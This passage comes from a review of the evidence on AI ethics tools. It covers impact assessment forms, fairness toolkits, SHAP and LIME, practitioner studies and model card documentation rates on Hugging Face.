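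The researchers also compared their template with those of Microsoft, NIST, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and the company Credo AI. They found that the other templates concentrate on risks and put legal questions in a separate section, while theirs gives equal space to benefits. Microsoft, NIST and the Ada Lovelace Institute supply long guides to filling in their forms, while the new template uses its 32 prompts instead. The researchers believe that following legislation closely will make assessments easier to compare between companies. That may be true for companies under the same law, but a Canadian department would still have to complete the Canadian form.

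### Checkbox ethics

A form can cover every legal requirement and still become a routine exercise, as the repeated answers on the Canadian form suggest. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) looked for evidence on whether practical approaches to AI ethics help organisations, with a focus on health care. The researchers searched for existing reviews and kept 17 of the 4,284 documents they found, eight about health and nine about AI in general. The 17 include the reviews by Morley, Prem, and Ayling and Chapman, so the paper's results partly repeat those already discussed.

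The reviews used more than 46 terms for the various approaches and seldom defined them. Some treated a toolkit as a collection of tools, and others as one type of tool. "Framework" could mean a practical instrument, a conceptual model or a set of guidelines. A hospital looking for an impact assessment under any of these names could easily find something else.

Kijewski and colleagues identified four barriers to adoption: many approaches demand a lot of skill and time, lack instructions, offer no way to judge success or are unknown to the people who might use them. One of the 17 reviews they studied found that more than 80% of toolkits came with no educational material on using them in an organisation, a particular problem for small businesses. In another review, on health, none of the tools came with an explanation of how its makers had ensured it was valid and reliable. Kijewski and colleagues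 studied reviews rather than completed forms, so they cannot show how often staff tick boxes without thinking.

They want shared definitions but oppose a single approach for everyone, because the right method depends on context and purpose. They also suggest judging any approach by its effect on ethical outcomes, its reliability, its ease of use and its acceptance by the people involved. A standard template could improve ease of use quite quickly, but that would not show whether it protects patients or benefit claimants. Few makers of these forms have published any evaluation.

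## Tests of whether the tools work

Kuehnert and colleagues counted 36.3% of the tools they reviewed as validated, accepting evidence of either ease of use or real effects. Researchers have often tested whether people can complete a form or run a piece of software, but seldom whether doing so improves decisions and AI systems. The few studies that come close to testing effects mostly measured what people said or noticed, and did not follow an AI system into use.

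### Usability and effectiveness

Usability is how easily the intended users can apply a tool, while effectiveness is how far the tool causes the result its makers want in a particular setting. For example, an impact assessment that a bank's staff find clear is usable even if it doesn't change the loan model they launch.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) point out in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* that the two aims can also conflict. Makers often want a tool to interrupt developers' usual way of working so that developers consider people they would otherwise overlook. Developers may find the interruption annoying and rate the tool as hard to use, but a faster version could lose the benefit. In one evaluation in the review, the evaluators compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saved time but might leave users understanding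 less, because they explored less.

A success in the laboratory is partial evidence that a tool works. It shows what evaluators call efficacy, meaning the tool produces the desired result under favourable conditions. A developer might use a toolkit to find a serious bias during a two-hour exercise, yet have no authority at work to delay a launch and fix it. Laboratory tests are a better guide to usability, because people operate the software in much the same way in the laboratory and at work.

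### How makers evaluate their tools

Berman and colleagues searched for tools in late 2022 and found 243. They removed 98, mostly because they were general frameworks, concepts or single formulas that nobody could apply directly. From the remaining 145 they chose 27 that varied in type, kind of maker and lifecycle stage, and read 37 publications about them. Companies had made 15 of the 27, and ten were software toolkits.

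Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two reported early results from workshop guides, one used in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The third asserted that its guide had an impact on society because it was effective in helping people explore ethical questions. The fourth observed that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. Across all 37, the most common methods were workshops (nine publications), worked examples (seven) and surveys that followed another activity (seven). The list of methods includes no controlled trials.

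The researchers picked the tools for variety, so four out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. They also read only public documents, so they would have missed any private company trials. But they tried to include widely adopted tools, which ought to have better evaluations than obscure ones. Even so, they found no evidence of use for seven of the 27. The criticism also comes from people who make such tools, since Madaio led the work on the fairness checklist that Microsoft hosts.

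Many evaluators called their tests "realistic" or "real world", but participants often worked alone on public datasets, such as the COMPAS records or a well-known set of German credit data. In one study, each participant played the decision maker for a team and reviewed a notebook of analysis, supposedly by a colleague. Participants read the analysis instead of discussing it, so the study could not show what happens when a manager disagrees or a deadline is near. Practitioners often describe these difficulties in interviews.

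Evaluators also tended to recruit through their own contacts, who may care more about ethics than the average developer, so a tool that worked for them could fail with other developers. When participants misused a tool, evaluators usually blamed its design rather than a lack of training. In one evaluation, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model had done with only the tool to help them. An experienced colleague might have helped, but the test did not provide one.

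### Studies of what people notice and decide

One of the clearest controlled comparisons tested a code of ethics rather than a tool. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. Telling participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group.

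The experiment could have missed a small effect, and people may answer a scenario differently from how they would act at work. It also tested a single exposure to a general code, so it isn't evidence against a form that a team works through over months. Still, the result suggests that showing developers good principles is not enough, which agrees with the older research on professional codes that Mittelstadt cited.

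A more specific document, the datasheet, did better. It records how a dataset was collected, what it contains and which uses it suits. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 participants a machine learning problem with a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The 11 who had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 who did not.

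Boyd's study is better evidence than most of what Berman and colleagues found, because it includes people who did the same task without the tool. But it covers only 23 people and one dataset, which Boyd chose for its problems. People who notice a problem also may not fix it. An engineer who says aloud that a dataset contains private information may still use it, particularly if no other dataset is available.

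Some studies have looked at tools over a longer period but without a comparison group. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) followed five student projects that had to use RESOLVEDD, a method from business ethics for working through a moral decision. The students showed more responsibility, even though they used the method only because the project required it. This is mildly encouraging for compulsory forms, since people may benefit from an exercise they did not choose. But every project used the method, so we can't tell how responsible the students would have been without it.

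Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested Canada's, Microsoft's and the US Chief Information Officers Council's impact assessment forms, all of which had been in real use at some point. They ran the test with 38 university students in one 80-minute online class of an AI ethics course. They randomly assigned the students to teams of three or four, in which each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team filled in one form for an imaginary video chatbot, which was general-purpose for half the teams and interviewed job applicants for the other half.

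The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, while average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Some raised issues that nobody had listed beforehand, such as people losing their jobs to the product, and more of them suggested specific remedies.

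Every team used a form, so there was no comparison group, and the forms may not have caused these changes. Talking to classmates about a chatbot's risks for over an hour could have had the same effect. The differences between the forms are more informative. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their main concerns, while nobody who used the other two forms did. Several who used the American form began to worry about children. In both cases, the form had explicitly mentioned the subject.

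Random assignment makes it less likely that these students already cared more about stereotyping or children. But the 38 students worked in teams of three or four, so there were at most 12 teams, or about two for each combination of form and product. Teammates influence each other, so the five students who mentioned stereotyping might reflect only two team conversations. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe their findings as preliminary.

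If the result holds up, fragmentation could lead two organisations with the same product to pick different forms and so notice different harms, and neither would know what it had missed. A longer form might help, but the students also criticised the forms' format and content, and doubted how well they could foresee or prevent harm.

Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, found a similar limit among developers working on their own models. From a survey of 213 tools, they chose four, including model cards and ALTAI, and applied them to language models for Portuguese. In 35 hours of interviews, the developers judged the tools useful for general ethical considerations. The tools did not deal with features such as idiomatic expressions or help the developers identify harms specific to Portuguese. The study relied on users' judgements of usefulness and had no comparison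 group, but the developers knew their models far better than students could know an imaginary chatbot.

### Methods taken out of their original setting

A tool can also contain a poor method that users might apply easily and confidently. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, looked for such methods in 18 tools that governments and international bodies had published or promoted. They found that seven (38.9%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised: the explanation methods SHAP and LIME, and fairness software that relies on the four-fifths rule for comparing selection rates.

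The rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring. Federal agencies generally treat a result below the 80% threshold as evidence of adverse impact. But under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. In 2023 the head of the agency that enforces equal employment law called the rule "a check" and warned employers against relying on it alone. Investigators use it at the start of an inquiry and then look at the circumstances.

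Programmers have built the 80% threshold into general fairness software, which people can use for decisions other than hiring and in countries where the American guidelines don't apply. The software leaves out the exceptions and the investigation that accompany the threshold in the guidelines. A bank in Singapore could treat 80% as a pass mark for its loans without knowing that the figure comes from American employment practice.

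SHAP is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 for dividing the result of a cooperative game among the players according to what each contributed. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the result. For a model that predicts Californian house prices, it might give the age of the houses in an area a value of −0.22 and the residents' income +0.92, meaning that age lowered the predicted price and income raised it.

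SHAP treats a model's inputs as players in a game, but someone has to decide what counts as a player, which is usually clear in an actual game. For example, a bank might record an applicant's income as both a monthly and an annual figure, and its model might rely on both equally. SHAP can then split the credit for income between them, so that each appears half as important as a single income figure would, even though nothing about the applicant has changed. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values represented. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

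LIME explains a single prediction by sampling similar cases at random and fitting a simpler model to them. Because the samples vary, a second run can produce a different explanation for the same prediction. A refused applicant might be told first that the main reason was income, and later that it was length of employment. This would be a much smaller problem for a developer looking for rough clues to a fault in the model than for an applicant who needs a reason to appeal against.

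The figure of 38.9% covers very different kinds of endorsement, as the details of the seven tools show.

| Publisher | Tool | Criticised method | How it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChileCompra, Chile's procurement agency | standard terms for buying AI | LIME | a possible way to explain a model |
| Inter-American Development Bank | data science handbook | Shapley values | a detailed workbook section |
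| NITI Aayog, an Indian government body | responsible AI document | SHAP, LIME | mentioned under explainability |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | fairness assessment method | all three, partly through fairness software | described as common; a related document warns that explanation methods can introduce bias |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP is part of the software |
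| US Government Accountability Office | accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | one example of guidance to consider |
| OECD | catalogue of tools and metrics | all three | 15 separate entries |

The American framework is listed only because it mentions AI Fairness 360. The criticism applies to only one of that toolkit's methods for reducing bias, whose documentation cites research that uses the 80% threshold. Kuehnert and colleagues count the same framework among their validated tools. Both classifications can be correct, because neither depends on whether an agency that followed the framework ended up with a fairer system.

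IAPP's *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, stated the finding more strongly, reporting that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". Kaye and Dixon had counted appearances of a method, including passing mentions, and the 18 tools were not a random sample. Their inspection does show that official bodies pass on methods whose limits specialists know well, often without saying when the methods are unsuitable.

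### Faults that appear in use

Inspecting documents also has limits. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compared how organisations had put tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore into practice. Kaye concluded that publishers should assess tools before release, but that some shortcomings may appear only when people use a tool in context.

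In the field report *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples* (Kaye, 2024), the official Rodrigo Moya describes using ChileCompra's standard terms when they were compulsory. Moya's agency hears appeals over medical leave, mostly from people with low incomes. It used the terms to hire one supplier to build a model that would speed up these cases, and another to audit an existing model for mental health claims.

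Moya thought that the terms gave too much weight to price and competition between suppliers, and too little to experience with bias, data protection and transparency. They also contained no guidance on how staff and a model should share a decision. A careful reader could perhaps have spotted both problems in the text, but a further concern would have been harder to foresee. Fairness assessments are meant to protect claimants, but if one finds only a small risk of biased decisions, people who want to automate the process completely can use the result to support their case. This could help to remove the official who might have caught a mistake.

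The same official reported benefits. The terms forced suppliers to analyse impacts and document their work, and they helped convince colleagues in other units, such as finance, that these criteria mattered. They also gave Moya a reason to spend time on ethical questions despite pressure on the budget and schedule. This is some evidence that the terms changed how people worked, though it rests on one manager's account. ChileCompra withdrew the terms after about a year because of a new procurement law, so there was little time to see whether claimants gained anything.

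The Canadian government has kept revising its algorithmic impact assessment. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that officials added questions about personal and de-identified data and adjusted the scoring to match. In 2023 they added an analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics. Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, two officials who oversee the assessment, said that departments produce better assessments when lawyers and subject specialists work with technical staff. IT departments had often handled the early assessments themselves.

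If they are right, the same form can work well or badly depending on who fills it in, which a test with individual participants would not show. Deshaies also said that the quality of the assessments had improved over five years. But the officials were judging forms from a programme they run, and a better-written form does not necessarily mean a better system. The revisions also make progress harder to measure, because a department that completed the form in 2019 used a slightly different version from one that completed it in 2024.

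### What a convincing trial would involve

Suppose several banks have a total of 186 teams about to start work on new lending models. Researchers could randomly assign half of the teams to complete an impact assessment form and the other half to spend the same number of hours discussing risks without one. Unlike the classroom study, this design would separate the effect of the form from the effect of the extra time.

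The researchers would have to choose a main outcome before the trial begins. This could be whether the team makes a substantial change to the design before launch, as judged by reviewers who don't know which teams used the form. A change is not always an improvement, so the reviewers should also test the finished models and later check how many wrongly refused applicants got their decisions corrected. That last check would take at least a year after launch, because learning which borrowers repay takes time.

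The number of teams needed comes from a standard calculation. If 30% of teams would change their design without the form and the form raises this to 50%, the researchers need 93 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the form raises it to 70%, they need 24 per group. The form's effect, if it has any, is probably closer to the smaller increase, and few companies have enough comparable teams to put 93 in each group.

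Banks would also have to let outsiders examine confidential models and risk embarrassing results. During the trial, staff would move between teams and take what they had learned with them. Assigning whole banks to one group or the other could prevent some of this, but 186 teams in ten banks would then provide much less information than 186 independent teams, because teams in the same bank tend to work alike. The makers of a tool may also want to update it halfway through the trial. Berman and colleagues note that the people who evaluate these tools often also develop them, with few resources for either job.

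Money would not solve every problem, because researchers have not agreed on which changes in a development process or finished system count as success, or on what a suitable control group would be. Berman and colleagues suggest that people affected by AI systems should help decide. For example, a bank might count a fall in complaints as an improvement, but applicants might point out that nobody had told them how to complain.

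Berman and colleagues recommend that toolmakers write down a theory of change, meaning the steps by which they expect a tool to have its effect, and test each step. A datasheet, for example, can prevent misuse only if the person documenting the dataset records the relevant facts and other developers read them before choosing their data. Boyd's participants opened the datasheet when they had one. If developers at a company never do, a short study could show this without the expense of a long trial.

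Governments could also introduce a compulsory form in some departments before others and compare how the departments' systems change over the same period. Canada lost most of that opportunity when it made its assessment a general requirement in 2019. The European Union's Article 27 assessment generally exempts systems already in use when the duty begins, so researchers could compare systems launched shortly before and after that date. However, companies that want to hide problems with their systems would have a good reason to launch early, which could bias the comparison.

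## What practitioners say about using the tools

There are few controlled trials of AI ethics tools, so most of the evidence on how practitioners use them comes from asking practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. ("Responsible AI" is the usual industry name for work on fairness, transparency, safety and similar aims.) The review concludes that practitioners use the tools much more than they did before 2022, but often lack the time, training or support to use them well.

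Of the studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only two used controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly what volunteers told researchers about their own work.

### A reported rise in use

In the early studies, many developers had never heard of toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 or Microsoft's Fairlearn until a researcher showed them one. A team might test a model for fairness after a public incident, or because one colleague pushed for it. Studies since 2023 describe practitioners who already audit products with these toolkits and adapt explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME for the people who will read the results. Some companies have created specialist jobs for this work, and some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation.

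Some of this change is probably real. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Because the same people took part both times, a change in who was recruited cannot explain the result. But they were describing a shift in attitudes, and people can take AI ethics more seriously without using any tools for it.

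The evidence on use is weaker because researchers recruited different kinds of people at different times. The reviewers cite several studies to show that few practitioners knew the toolkits in the past, including Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. For that study, the researchers interviewed only people who had never used a fairness toolkit, so the interviews can't show how common such people were.

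The recent studies in the comparison have a similar problem. The reviewers say that Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, observed practitioners fitting a fairness checklist into their existing work, and call this a notable shift. But the researchers had asked their 13 participants to customise the checklist, and only four had used an AI ethics checklist before. Other recent studies recruited specialists in AI fairness.

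Suppose that 10% of ordinary developers and 60% of specialists use a toolkit, and that neither figure changes over time. A researcher who interviewed developers in 2020 and specialists in 2024 would record a rise in use from 10% to 60%. Hiring specialists is a change, but it doesn't show that anyone else in the company has started using the tools.

The participants are also mostly Western, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. All nine reviewers had published studies of this kind, and they began their search with 45 papers they already knew. Five of the reviewers work at Microsoft Research, including two who helped design the fairness checklist that Microsoft hosts. But the group then searched widely, and much of what they report is unflattering to companies and toolmakers.

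RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) reports on an online workshop that a UK national research programme held for toolmakers, companies and officials in April 2025. It states that there is little evidence that any of the tools in the OECD's catalogue are widely used. The workshop did not measure use, so this does not show that use is low.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The same few products, such as Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360, SHAP and model cards, appear repeatedly in the industry studies. Companies could regularly use a dozen well-known tools while most of the catalogue's 900 or so entries have hardly any users. RAi UK's "any" is probably too strong, though, since the catalogue includes several of those well-known tools.

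### Using a fairness toolkit for the first time

Deng and colleagues (2022) watched people work with the toolkits, which makes their study more informative than most interview studies. Of 41 practitioners who responded to their advertisement, 11 completed the exercise. All had encountered fairness problems at work. Each received data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to predict who needed extra tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to use it to assess and improve their model while thinking aloud.

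Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring characteristics such as sex, and none considered whether the remaining data might reveal what they had left out. Researchers call this mistake "fairness through unawareness". A bank that deletes sex from its loan data may still have each applicant's occupation and working hours, and a model can recover much of the same information from them. If the bank deletes sex from all its records, it can also no longer compare approval rates for men and women.

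The toolkits also influenced what people tried to predict. Seven participants had set up the task as regression, predicting a number such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts students into categories, because both toolkits supported it better. This can change who gets help when tutoring hours are limited, because a student just below the cut-off gets the same yes-or-no label as one who is failing badly. Only two participants objected to letting the software shape the problem.

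Most participants copied code straight from the toolkits' examples. Their limited time may have encouraged this, but they said they would do the same at work. In a separate online survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

A study of eleven beginners can't show how often such mistakes happen, and people with more practice presumably make fewer. Other studies have found misuse, though. According to a review by Deng and colleagues (2026), a 2023 study by Balayn and others found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant or whether they were suitable. Some then used the measures they had picked to argue that a model was fair. The bank in the earlier loan example could do the same with the two measures its model passed. The review also describes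 a 2020 study in which data scientists used charts they did not fully understand to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour.

Part of the difficulty is that people turn to toolkits to learn about fairness, but the toolkits are mostly written for people who already understand it. In the 2022 survey, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn the concepts and terms. One interview participant found the AI Fairness 360 method name "DisparateImpactRemover" less intuitive than Fairlearn's "CorrelationRemover". Several participants liked a Fairlearn dashboard that displayed results as charts, partly because they could show it to managers, but the Fairlearn team has since stopped developing it.

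Deng and colleagues (2022) suggest building warnings about common mistakes into toolkits, such as a message that appears when someone deletes a sensitive characteristic. They acknowledge that a toolkit has to be quick enough for busy people to adopt, but that making it too easy may encourage careless use.

### Time, training and authority

More than 120 of the 161 studies in the 2026 review mention that companies give ethics work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. More than 120 also report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for it, even when it is part of their job. These counts of papers show how often researchers hear the complaints, not what share of companies they apply to. Some researchers also ask about obstacles directly, which makes people more likely to mention them.

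*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) describes in detail what happens in practice when fairness work has low priority. While developing the fairness checklist that Microsoft hosts, Madaio, Stark and colleagues interviewed or held workshops with 48 practitioners working on 37 products and services. Many said their teams found fairness problems by chance, for example when an engineer noticed something odd and mentioned it to a colleague at the next desk.

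Participants worried that raising a problem would give them a reputation for holding up launches and harm their careers. One, who had no official point at which to raise concerns, felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another said that competitors released new versions every week. Many hoped that a checklist would make raising problems an ordinary part of the job, because teams under pressure first drop whatever isn't an official process.

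Backing from senior staff mattered as much as procedure, and a checklist doesn't provide it on its own. When a chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, one participant described the effect as "magic", because somebody senior had now asked for the work.

Participants also said that their teams had processes for monitoring speed, revenue and user numbers after launch, but usually none for fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. The academic reviews found few tools for deployment and monitoring, and these accounts suggest that many companies had no routine for using such tools anyway.

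Of the 71 people who started the 2022 survey, 56 completed at least one section and only 21 finished, so its figures come from small numbers. Among 31 respondents to whom the question applied, five said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it did not and 11 were unsure. Eleven respondents said their employer would provide enough time and resources to deal with a fairness concern, and ten said it would not. The researchers advertised in online communities interested in machine learning and fairness, so the average company may well do worse.

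Better training would not remove all of these obstacles. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners compare an AI system's performance for different groups of people. Practitioners had trouble choosing performance measures, deciding which groups to examine and collecting the data. Training could help them choose measures. But the researchers also found that business pressures led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups, which even a well-trained data scientist usually cannot change.

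The 2026 review left out studies that covered only public bodies. In *Operationalizing AI Ethics in the Public Sector*, Canedo, Mendes and colleagues surveyed 87 Brazilian civil servants from federal, state and municipal agencies. They report that 18.6% of organisations have dedicated ethics roles or committees, and that over half never run ethics training. If several respondents worked for the same agency, these are percentages of respondents, not of organisations. They repeated an earlier survey of AI practitioners and found a similar gap between awareness and practice. They attribute the gap in Brazil mainly to weak institutions and less to individuals' abilities.

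Start-ups have particular difficulty finding time for this work, according to Deng and colleagues (2026). Participants at RAi UK's workshop said that small companies struggle to justify the cost of a toolkit when they can't estimate its benefit. They added that firms hesitate to invest in a tool that new regulations may soon make obsolete, and that having so many similar toolkits can leave people unable to choose one.

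Legal duties seem to help practitioners get funding for ethics work. In many interview studies, practitioners said they cited existing or expected regulation to persuade their managers to pay for it. Companies sometimes act before a law takes effect, so the timetable matters. The European Union's decision to postpone its fundamental rights assessments until December 2027 has probably made that argument harder to use for now. Managers who act only because of a regulation may want no more than a completed form.

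### Adapting a general checklist

More than 100 of the reviewed studies report that tools and guidelines are too abstract or general for the work people do. This complaint has persisted even as reported use has risen. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations still had trouble applying the guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines did not match particular stages of development. In a 2025 study of how organisations manage responsible AI, Reuel and others likewise called for policies and documents to cover the whole life of a system, not just its outputs.

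The makers of general tools often tell users to adapt them. Madaio and colleagues (2024) studied how much work this takes, using the fairness checklist that some of them had helped design. They interviewed 13 people from seven organisations, including engineers, data scientists, managers and a designer, for about an hour each. The participants customised the checklist for their own projects and sketched how their teams would use it.

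The participants had to add rules for their field, such as American privacy law on health records, and decide which checklist items to leave out. They also had to fit the checklist in with existing reviews and software. One suggested attaching it to the privacy review, because staff were already tired of reviews. This would save effort, but Madaio and colleagues warn that a team might then treat fairness as just part of privacy.

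Some items on the checklist were hard to turn into tasks, such as considering whom a system will give power to or take power from. One participant loved this question but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" For a loan model, someone would have to turn it into a task with a deadline, such as finding out whether refused applicants can reach a person who can reverse the decision.

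It was also unclear who should do the translation. Many checklists and toolkits seem to assume that data scientists will use them, but participants mostly expected product or project managers to do the adapting, with help from technical colleagues. Nearly all said they were unsure who owned the process. Several didn't know who would decide whether an item was complete, and some wondered whether the checklist needed an official approver.

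Adapting a tool badly can leave gaps in it. Madaio and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a team used a template to document one dataset, then modified the template for another dataset that seemed similar. The original template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and the team did not add them.

All this effort was useful because it made people talk, a benefit that most of the beginners in the 2022 toolkit study missed. A participant who worked on health projects said that the team discussed its checklist at the start of each project. When someone later questioned why the data included race or gender, colleagues could refer back to that discussion and explain that they needed this information to measure differences between groups.

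The study can't show how common such discussions are, because most participants had never used an AI ethics checklist and were describing what they would do with one. They had also agreed to spend an hour on the subject, and less interested colleagues might have deleted the difficult items.

### Staff who see no problem to solve

Volunteers for studies of AI ethics tools are likely to care about AI ethics already. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn about other practitioners by observing roughly 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one organisation in 2023, and by interviewing its governance staff and data scientists.

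The organisation had most of what the earlier participants had asked for. Its governance team supplied templates, step-by-step instructions, training and personal coaching. Data scientists still largely ignored the templates or did the minimum when their managers asked. One skipped the fairness section of a design template and completed only the part that helped with an immediate task. Another, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

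Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, only to show clients that it had complied. Anyone who saw only the finished documents would have thought the team had used the tool in the ordinary way, so public records may also be misleading.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly responsible. Many of the best-known stories about unfair AI concern race or gender, so people whose models use neither may think AI ethics is irrelevant to their work and overlook privacy, safety or harm to other groups. This is plausible, but the observations did not test it.

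The researchers saw only one organisation, could not record the meetings and may have missed informal conversations. Their evidence is still a useful check on the reported rise in use. The review describes regular use of the tools from 2023, the year the researchers made these observations. Someone who interviewed only the governance team could have concluded that this work was well established in the organisation.

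For a second study, Nahar and colleagues advertised for people interested in evaluating machine learning in general, and screened out those with a strong interest in ethics. Each of the 29 participants assessed their own project using questions from Microsoft's impact assessment template. In the first task, six people listed no harms. One, who worked on software that generates code, spent two minutes on the task and considered harm to society very unlikely in that field. After reading invented stories about how the system might cause harm, this person accepted that it could work less well for code written in languages other than English.

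In the experiment that used these stories, surprising and specific ones held people's attention longer than generic ones. The participants' starting attitudes are more relevant to uptake. Nahar and colleagues classed two as openly resistant to responsible AI and six as indifferent. Seven followed their employers' rules, nine knew little but were keen to learn, and five turned out to be strongly motivated after all. Because the participants were screened, these numbers don't represent the profession, but they do suggest that an easier form would help some people more than others. It would save time for the seven who already follow the rules, but it wouldn't help the person who sees no possible harm to identify any.

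### Designing tools with their users

Many researchers recommend co-design, in which the people who will use a tool help make it. Evidence from aviation and surgery offers some support for this. Madaio and colleagues (2020) describe how aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, sometimes with disastrous results. In surgery, one study found that checklists were used more and worked better when the people involved had helped design and introduce them.

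Practitioners helped shape the fairness checklist. Existing AI ethics checklists were often organised by principle, but participants wanted one that followed their workflow, so the final version has six stages, from first idea to maintenance after launch. Participants also identified moments when their teams already paused and could discuss the items. Some feared that colleagues would manipulate fixed targets, so teams using the checklist define their own fairness criteria. This makes it harder to treat the checklist as a test to pass, but teams have to set the thresholds themselves.

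Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review, 19 proposed something new for a particular application, field or stage of development, many of them designed with practitioners. One example is Farsight, which researchers developed with ten AI practitioners. It helps people identify possible harms from language models while they are still building a prototype. Another example is the impact assessment template by Bogucka and colleagues.

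RAi UK describes a longer test at the IT company Kainos. Managers there used a set of cards in their own projects, and researchers surveyed them every week for eight weeks. Each card had questions about one of 16 aspects of responsible innovation. The managers generally liked the cards, which prompted them to ask whether AI was the right solution. They were less sure about the extra time and how clients would react. The researchers are now working with the company to fit the questions into its normal process for delivering projects.

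Even by practitioners' own standards, co-design has limits. Forty-eight practitioners helped design the fairness checklist, but four years later the participants in the 2024 study still had to do a lot of work to adapt it to their projects. A tool made for one hospital or bank would need less adapting there but more at another. If every organisation designed its own tools, catalogues would grow longer and results would be harder to compare.

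Developers also can't speak for everyone a system affects. Deng and colleagues (2026) found that companies increasingly consult users, but mostly through staff such as user researchers, and after settling the main features. A checklist a bank's engineers helped write might fit their schedule but leave out a question that a refused applicant would ask.

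## What public records show about use

Some AI ethics tools leave public records, such as a model card on a website or an audit that an employer must post by law. Outsiders can count these records without relying on practitioners' accounts of their own work. To turn a count into a rate of use, they also need to know how many systems or organisations could have used the tool, and why the rest left no record. The records so far suggest that developers often leave voluntary documents unfinished, and that a legal duty works best when officials know which systems it covers.

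### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face encourages people who upload a model to its platform to add a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models there on 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, or 42.8%. (The paper gives 44.2%, which doesn't match its counts.) But the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

A model without a card may be a student's experiment that nobody else uses, or its maker may have documented it in a research paper. Private models, such as a bank's own loan model, don't appear on the platform.

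The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, which helps other developers reproduce it. Far fewer described its weaknesses. Keywords can miss a limitation mentioned under another heading, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, and these were usually averages over a whole test set. Even cards with an evaluation section therefore rarely gave separate results for different groups, which model cards were originally meant to include.

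Software generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact, because two tools for building models automatically add an emissions estimate to the card. A person apparently wrote the other 97, which appear in 0.3% of all cards. Automation is an effective way to fill in a field, but only with facts that software can record, which would not include the unsuitable uses of a bank's loan model.

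Lack of time does not fully explain the empty sections. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research needed about 40 minutes for each card, though nobody can report the results of a fairness test that the developer never ran. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models, which gives developers a reason to write cards but doesn't show that people used the models more carefully.

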